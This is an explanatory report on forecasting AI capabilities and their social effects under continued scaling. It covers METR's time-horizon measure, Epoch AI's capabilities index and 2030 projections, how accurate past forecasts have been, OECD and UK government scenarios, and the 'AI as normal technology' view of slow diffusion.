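# Forecasting AI capabilities and their social effects if current scaling continues

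## What is forecast when scaling continues

Business-as-usual scaling is the continued growth of computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency in deep learning, without a deliberate halt or a change of paradigm. Deep learning is the method behind the leading AI systems of the 2020s. A developer builds a large network of adjustable numbers, and a training program tunes those numbers on examples until the network performs well. Since about 2010, much of the improvement in such systems has come from doing this on a larger scale. Forecasts that assume business-as-usual scaling describe what AI systems would be able to do if developers carried on as they do now, and what would then change in work, science, security and politics.

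Business-as-usual scaling excludes some futures, such as one in which a law or treaty stops large training runs, or one in which a new kind of AI owes little to deep learning. *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, lists the most credible causes of a break in the trend: a turn in investor sentiment or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how developers produce AI, such as the automation of much AI research. Automated research is a borderline case, because developers could reach it by continuing to scale. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and which work through a problem at length before answering, are another. They depend on a newer training method, but they fall within business-as-usual scaling because they are deep-learning models and improve with more computation.

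### From inputs to effects

A forecast that starts with chips and ends with jobs has to cover six stages: inputs, pretraining loss, test performance, performance in real use, diffusion and social effects.

The inputs are compute, data and better methods. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For the largest models, it has grown four to five times a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses on a task. Algorithmic progress means improvements that reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from these improvements. For example, a developer with four times the training compute and methods three times as efficient would have twelve times the effective compute.

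Language models are first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later trained to be usable assistants. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in the first stage, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to compute, model size and data. This is the most regular of the relationships that these forecasts rely on, and Epoch AI found little public evidence that it has stopped holding.

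The abilities people want from a model are harder to predict than its pretraining loss, and later training can raise test scores without changing that loss. Across many models, training compute accounted for a little under half of the variation (R² = 0.45) in scores on GPQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of PhD-level science questions. Predictions are more accurate when one laboratory scales up a single training recipe. They are least accurate for emergence, the appearance in larger models of a measured ability that smaller ones showed little sign of. Epoch AI notes that while models still score at the level of random guessing, it is hard to predict how much more compute they need to start improving, but further progress is usually predictable once the first signs appear. This difficulty matters most for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm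 if someone used or misdirected them, such as breaking into defended networks unaided.

A good test score may also fail to carry over to real use. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, contains only problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, so almost all are small fixes to one or two files. Real software work includes much larger and vaguer tasks.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits after it becomes available. Unreliable output, running costs, missing specialist data and the need to reorganise work around the tool can all slow it. A biochemist who can predict a molecule's structure on a computer may run fewer experiments, but then has to spend time working out which ones are still necessary. Such work can become a bottleneck, a task that AI does not speed up and that limits the gain from speeding up other tasks. AI development also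 has bottlenecks. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work there 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and research also needs compute for experiments.

Social effects are the last stage to forecast, and a forecast can be right about every earlier stage and still get them wrong. Epoch AI expects AI to lead to a great deal of new early-stage research in molecular biology by 2030, but it also expects that the drugs that pass clinical trials by 2030 are already in development today. A forecaster could therefore predict the research correctly and still be quite wrong about the medicines available by then.

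Arguments about whether scaling is "hitting a wall" often conflate different claims. The phrase can mean that scaling laws stop holding, that loss keeps falling but test scores improve less than expected, or only that money, chips and power are harder to get than before. Epoch AI finds only the last of these persuasive, and does not think it will clearly constrain training before 2030. Forecasters also make predictions that are too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do unaided, describes predictions about software engineering that looked much too conservative a month after they were made. Those predictions were about test performance, so their failure doesn't show how quickly firms will adopt better models.

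### The time horizon

Two measures of capability recur in these forecasts. The one in more familiar units is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when a model is expected to complete it with 50% probability. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

The work starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of thirty takes about eight hours. Every task has a clear goal and an automatic scorer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from the original 170 tasks to 228.

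METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. If there is no usable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, as it does for most long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human timings.

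AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act step by step. Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR does this on a small, separate set of tasks before the real test. An elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed on a test and how it could perform with better methods. When METR changed its testing software, its estimate for OpenAI's model o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and a task-by-task comparison confirmed that o3 had scored somewhat higher under the old setup.

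Last comes the curve. For each model METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the fraction is one half whatever the value of β, and this is the 50% point. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on a two-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. If a user needs success four times out of five, then, the horizon is two hours instead of eight. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

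The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ considerably. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take humans roughly that long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The calculation does not include the time the AI takes, which is usually much shorter than the human's.

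The time horizon measured for any one model is a rough estimate. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR found that the largest source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks, which often moves a result by a factor of two in either direction. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that range by May 2026. The trend across models is more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's score together. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, length makes little difference to how hard a task is for AI. A tenfold rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30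 minutes to five hours.

METR measures a model's time horizon by how long tasks take people who are new to them, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do an experienced employee's full day of work. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. By that ratio, eight hours of a contractor's work would take an employee who knows the code about half an hour to an hour and a half.

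The result also holds only for the kinds of task METR used. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which would reduce an eight-hour horizon to between about five and 12 minutes. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and agents did worse on METR's messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes a person longer to fix. METR therefore warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

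### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Combining them helps because a benchmark separates models only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Two strong recent models would both come close to full marks on an old test of common sense, so neither test alone can show a trend over many years.

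The solution comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them by the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

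Models and tests can all be placed on one scale because the tests have models in common. Suppose an old model and a mid-level model have both taken an easy test, and the mid-level model and a new model have both taken a hard one. The mid-level model then links the old and new models, which have no test in common. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores, so nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores, uses each model's best result on each benchmark, and corrects the scores for lucky guessing.

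The resulting numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with six a year for models without reasoning training.

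Measuring capability with a single number treats it as one thing, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field, and developers can inflate a model's ECI by tuning it to popular benchmarks.

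The ECI and the time horizon both belong to the stage of test performance, and they mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found a correlation of R² = 0.85 between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, five points on the ECI corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Some of the current agreement is built in, because the index now includes METR's results among its benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian observe that the ECI can draw on many more benchmarks because it isn't measured in human time, but that this makes its unit harder to understand.

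### Divergence, and a worked example

Divergence is any lasting difference in pace between what AI systems can do and what they change in society, in either direction. It takes four forms:

- Effects lag capability when models can already do a task but firms, regulators or professions have yet to reorganise around them.
- Effects run ahead of wide use when a few users, or the mere expectation of AI, change something before most people have adopted it, as a single attacker with a dangerous capability could.
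- Progress is uneven across fields when models advance much further in one kind of work, such as programming, than in another, such as operating a computer by sight.
- Capability exists but is unseen when a model stays inside a laboratory or testers fail to elicit its best, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development itself.

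The first kind can be large. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, about the pace METR measured on its original tasks for models released since 2024, it doubles three and a third times in a year, which is tenfold growth. If the best model could do one-hour tasks half the time, a model a year later could do ten-hour tasks half the time. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow about 3.3-fold in a year, the figure that *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares with the faster pace.

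Suppose also that over the same year the share of firms using AI rises from 10% to 20%, that AI raises the output of each firm using it by 10%, and that the firms are of equal size and do not affect one another. AI then adds 10% of 10%, or 1%, to total output at the start of the year and 2% at the end. Its contribution to output rises by one percentage point in a year in which the time horizon grows tenfold.

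The second calculation does not include the horizon, which can affect output only by leading more firms to use AI or by raising each firm's gain. If the better models also doubled the gain per firm, to 20%, AI would add 4% to output at the end of the year, and the economy would have gained three percentage points instead of one.

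## The view that trends hold to 2030 and social effects come later

In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI argues that the trends behind recent AI progress will probably last until 2030, and that many of the social effects will take longer. The report extends a trend unless there is a clear reason for it to end. Epoch AI notes that extending the 2020 trend in training compute would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

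### Why extend the trends

The argument assumes that compute limits AI progress more than ideas or data do. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, but the most valuable ones have been general methods for using more compute, and there is some evidence that researchers need a lot of compute to find them. Developers can also turn compute into data by having models produce worked solutions and training on those. If this is right, forecasters can roughly estimate how fast AI will improve from how much compute developers will have. Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. It accepts that AI could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the main limit.

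It also assumes that once models start to make progress on a task, they usually keep improving as developers scale them up. Epoch AI turned this into dated forecasts by taking the record scores on a benchmark, rescaling them so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score, and fitting an S-shaped curve to them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date when the score reaches one half, and k sets how fast the score rises. The formula does not include compute, so the forecast holds only if compute and everything else that produced the past scores keep growing as before.

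Progress on such a curve looks slow at first. A rise from 2% to 4% takes almost as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as long as a rise from 10% to 12%. A benchmark on which the best model has slowly reached 4% may therefore be solved within a year or two.

Epoch AI treats the results as a minimum, because models may also learn to do things that no benchmark covers. Even this minimum could be too high if a benchmark is easier than the work it is meant to represent, or if developers have tuned their models to the test. Epoch AI replies that older benchmarks had the same faults, but that the models that solved them were still better at related work.

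Epoch AI does not predict when AI will reach general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. Benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI. In 2025, Epoch AI also had no trend to extend for some tasks, such as proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help, because models had made no progress on them. This can change quickly, as it did with reasoning models. Many researchers had expected that models would need a better way to use compute while answering, but nobody could have predicted from earlier models' scores when developers would find one.

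### Projections by field, and the results so far

In software, Epoch AI expected that by 2030 AI would fix bugs, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems on its own. SWE-bench was on course to be solved in 2026, and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that each take a person about eight hours, in 2027. Epoch AI was less sure about open-ended projects, such as building a new database from general requirements, because no benchmark covered them well and engineers might still have to read and repair the agents' code.

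The SWE-bench forecast is now hard to score. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI reviewed marked correct solutions as wrong. The task-length forecast looks too slow because Epoch AI used METR's older estimate that time horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year, a third of the pace measured since 2024.

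In mathematics, Epoch AI thought that models could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027, but they did so sooner. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

FrontierMath scores also show how much a fitted curve depends on its starting point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score around the start of 2025 as 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% after it, rising to 40.7% by the end of the year. A curve that starts at 2% and reaches 40.7% a year later would reach about 91% after nine more months, while one that starts at 24% would reach only about 55%. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives the actual score in September 2026 as 94%.

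A high score on FrontierMath does not necessarily mean that AI can do research. The problems have answers that a computer can check, many of them numbers, and Epoch AI warned that models might find some by brute force. Epoch AI expected AI to become an assistant that sketches arguments, finds relevant results and translates proofs into a form that software can check. It said only that AI could plausibly prove substantial results on its own before 2030.

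According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. In September it seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, although formal validation could take several years. The minimum forecast for mathematics was correct but not very informative, because the most important advance came on a task that Epoch AI had used as an example of one without a trend.

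Epoch AI made separate forecasts in molecular biology for specialised tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and for general assistants. It expected specialised tools to solve PoseBusters, a test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, within a few years. It expected predicting whether any two proteins will interact to take longer, because models still predicted many interactions that do not exist. The main obstacle for these tools is data, which scientists can often get only by running more experiments. Epoch AI expected general assistants to be able to answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030.

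AI already beat conventional weather forecasting methods by 10% to 30% on variables such as temperature, wind and rainfall. One system, GenCast, could produce a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, while the leading conventional methods take hours on a supercomputer. Epoch AI expected the next gains to come from better predictions of rare events such as hurricanes and more accurate probabilities, rather than from forecasting further ahead. It set no target scores for weather, and most of its biology forecasts run to 2030, so the method has so far been tested only in software and mathematics.

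### The forecast of social effects

Epoch AI was much more cautious about what these abilities would change. It expected AI to raise researchers' productivity by at least 10% to 20%, but only in work that does not involve physical experiments. Suppose a biologist spends half of a 40-hour week at a desk and AI raises hourly output for that work by 20%. The 20 hours of desk work then take about 16 hours and 40 minutes, which saves about 8% of the week.

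The 10% to 20% figure came from randomised trials of programmers who used Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from late 2023. Six of the seven studies that Epoch AI considered found that AI sped programmers up or raised their output by 20% to 70%. The seventh, which arguably had the most thorough method, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down by about 20%. Epoch AI therefore had reason to choose a low figure, but it was extending the result to mathematicians and biologists, for whom it had no comparable trials. AI has also improved so much since 2023 that those trials are weak evidence about the tools of 2026.

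Epoch AI expected digital work to advance further than physical work. It rated how seriously the usual obstacles to adopting AI affect each field. It rated software favourably on all of them, because programmers can check results quickly and mistakes usually have minor consequences. It rated predicting the behaviour of molecules poorly on reliability and data. Epoch AI did not expect a shortage of computing power to prevent wide use. It calculated that giving every worker in the world one high-end AI chip for the tasks they could do remotely would take about 250 million chips, less than half the number it projected for 2030.

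Medicines are the clearest case of a delayed effect. A new drug typically takes eight years to complete trials and approval, so one that entered trials in September 2025 would reach the market in about 2033. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the same research, therefore predicts that few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited even from the AI tools of 2025. AI could save more time before trials start. One study found a median of 28 years between the first research on a new biological target and the first clinical trial. If AI halved that time without shortening trials or approval, the whole process would take about 22 years instead of 36.

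Epoch AI also estimated how much AI could add to the economy. Workers could do about 34% of US work tasks remotely. If AI doubled output on a tenth of those tasks, GDP would rise by 1% to 2%, and if it doubled output on half of them, GDP would rise by 6% to 10%. The gains are smaller than the share of tasks because tasks depend on one another. For example, a software company that doubles its programming but not its sales effort will probably not double its revenue. The estimate doesn't include dates for these gains, but Epoch AI cites a precedent for delay: online sales took about a decade to match the large investments technology companies made in 1999.

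None of these forecasts had reached its target date by December 2026. The drug forecast is fairly safe because trials take a long time regardless of what AI can do. The productivity forecast is more likely to be wrong, and higher test scores cannot settle it because it concerns how much more people get done. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, which is consistent with a delay. Revenue has grown faster. Epoch AI expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026.

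### How accurate capability forecasts have been

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress in recent years, but earlier forecasts were not always too low. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their forecasts after six years and judged them "just right" overall.

Forecasts made in 2022 were less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament from that year whose participants included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. AI later scored much higher than the participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters' predictions were the furthest off.

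Todd found a similar pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts. The table compares some forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
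|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median, Epoch AI) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median, Epoch AI) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
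| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have done so in less than two years. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI in general, but gave this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new idea.

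Some of this record reflects the fact that Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026. By then, a forecast for the end of the year could already be too low, but nobody could yet know that it was too high. The forecasts for the end of 2025, which had already come due, look better. The survey medians were about right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

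At least one well-known forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%, which means a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 months. Even so, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion that the scenario predicted for the largest AI company that month.

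Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also interpreted low benchmark scores as if progress were linear. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher whose forecasts looked too cautious within a month, was also unsure which trend to follow. On January 14, 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* recounts that Cotra raised that estimate to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

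In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's tasks cannot reliably measure a horizon that long, but Claude Mythos Preview's result in May showed that the first forecast had been too cautious.

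Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning for very long tasks. One person has to hold a one-hour debugging problem in mind, but a team can usually divide a month of software work into parts. If that holds for most large projects, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing up a six-month project well could take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need.

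### Whether forecasts of social effects were also too low

Forecasts of how much people would use AI and pay for it were mostly too low, like the forecasts of capability. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

Forecasts about the whole economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But this was easy to predict, because a large effect on an entire economy within two years would have been very unusual. Their success does not show that they can predict when a large effect will come.

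Some forecasts of social effects were too high. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent public predictions, of which five had come due by August 2026. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four failed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are too few to measure a general bias.

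A forecaster who has underestimated capability should therefore not raise every forecast of social effects by the same amount. Forecasts of use and revenue err in the same direction as forecasts of capability, but forecasts of effects on jobs and professions do not. Use and revenue can grow as soon as customers sign up, while effects on jobs and professions also depend on what employers do with the tools.

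### Government scenarios

Two recent government exercises describe several possible futures rather than choosing the most likely one, so that officials can ask how a policy would work in each.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, published four in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, vary the speed of AI progress:

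- If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- If progress slows, AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- If progress continues, AI can do many professional computer tasks that take people a month, with only general direction.
- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks.

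Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario with nine scores from 1 to 5, for abilities such as language, creativity, vision and handling objects, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the accelerating scenario, AI systems reach 5 on seven abilities, but only 4 on handling objects and on acting independently in the physical world.

That scenario also assumes that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, there are about 15 doublings in the 56 months from October 2025 to mid-2030, compared with eight if every doubling takes seven months.

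The OECD scores measure only what AI can do. Hobbs and colleagues treat adoption as a factor that could speed up or slow down progress, for example by encouraging or discouraging investment, but adoption can also change independently of progress. In the scenario where progress stalls, firms continue to find uses for existing AI. In the scenario where it accelerates, they note that the public could adopt AI slowly, and turn against it, if the technology advances faster than institutions can adapt.

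Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the four scenarios because they found too little evidence to rule any of them out. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected 2030 to fall within the slowing and continuing scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The paper's evidence ends in October 2025. Advances in 2026 have since ruled out a halt at the 2025 level, though progress could still stall at a higher one.

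The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, sets out five scenarios that differ in six respects: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and cooperation between countries. The office's 2023 scenarios treated labour displacement as part of adoption. The new set separates them because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. The table gives the scores for four of the scenarios, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

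| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and limited computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff, unemployment stays stable and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and weaker consumer spending cancels almost all the expected growth.

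Slow Burn and Open Frontier also have the same level of AI capability, but Open Frontier has more adoption and more job losses, largely because firms can cheaply adapt powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the fifth scenario, Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, while competition between the US and China leads developers to neglect safety.

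The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each of its scenarios is. The scenarios are meant for testing policies, so they leave out anything the UK government might do in response, and the Office expects the real future to combine parts of several. This makes them useful for planning but hard to prove wrong, whereas Epoch AI's forecasts have dates and can be checked, and some have already proved too slow. The lowest capability score in the UK scenarios describes AI that still cannot make breakthroughs on its own in 2030, but AI had already done so in mathematics by the autumn of 2026.

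None of the five scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that people will use AI more as it improves, because it will be more reliable and they will trust it more. It acknowledges that AI could improve without being used more if access is limited, or if laws, organisations and culture continue to hinder its use. It adds that fewer people might then lose their jobs, even though AI could do the work.

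## The view that society absorbs AI slowly whatever models can do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something close to the combination missing from the UK scenarios, highly capable AI with slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that AI will take decades to transform most fields.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor address some confusion over the word "normal". They expect AI to have profound effects, which they think are harder to predict than the technology itself. By calling AI normal, they mean that it will affect society as other powerful general-purpose technologies have. A long chain of causes connects a better model to a change in society. Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, and many obstacles to using it lie outside the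 AI system, so a better design cannot remove them.

### Four stages and what slows each

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt a theory of how innovations spread and divide the process into four stages. The examples in the table come from a talk Narayanan gave at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What appears | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
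| Innovation | Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, safety and unusual cases |
| Early adoption | New uses by individuals | People making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Changes to organisations, laws and ways of working | Extreme personalisation | Regulation and the need for many people to agree |

On this view, invention can be fast, but a model that passes a test still has to be turned into a product. Prospect magazine's account of the essay gives two examples: AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars have taken far longer to develop than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

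Once a product works, people have to learn what to do with it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

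Adaptation is the least predictable stage. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station dates from 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920.

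Narayanan and Kapoor think people overestimate how fast AI diffuses because they confuse diffusion with deployment. A developer can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, quotes their essay's figures on use: 40% of adults had used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

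These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and one of them shows how quickly an obstacle can disappear. Use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, because ChatGPT now switched to reasoning automatically and users no longer had to learn to make that choice. A product update can't remove a licensing rule or a hospital's liability for mistakes, so the evidence about organisations and laws supports this view better than the evidence about individual users does.

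Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, where earlier software has already captured most of the gains. Regulation often keeps the bottlenecks from speeding up. In law and science, competition can also cancel the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many documents, the court has more to read and neither client is better off.

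### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think breakthroughs in capability count against their view or that disappointing models support it. They think the rise in interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed many people came from a misreading. By the same reasoning, AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 do not test the argument, because they belong to the stage of invention and the argument is about how quickly society absorbs AI.

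They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI can repeatedly improve itself, although they expect outside obstacles to remain even then. They are also developing a project to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. If agents reached that point and the field then changed quickly, the obstacles would have been weaker than they thought.

The most specific prediction in "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Good forecasters may already get nearly everything they can from the available information, so more calculation may not help as much as it does in chess, where computers beat people. The prediction allows for a tie. A clear and lasting lead for AI would refute it,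 but would be weak evidence about how quickly hospitals or courts change.

The general argument is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core claim very weak and say many readers find it almost tautological. The claim that transformation will take decades is much stronger. If a regulated profession reorganised around AI within two or three years of a new capability, that would be direct evidence against the claim of decades.

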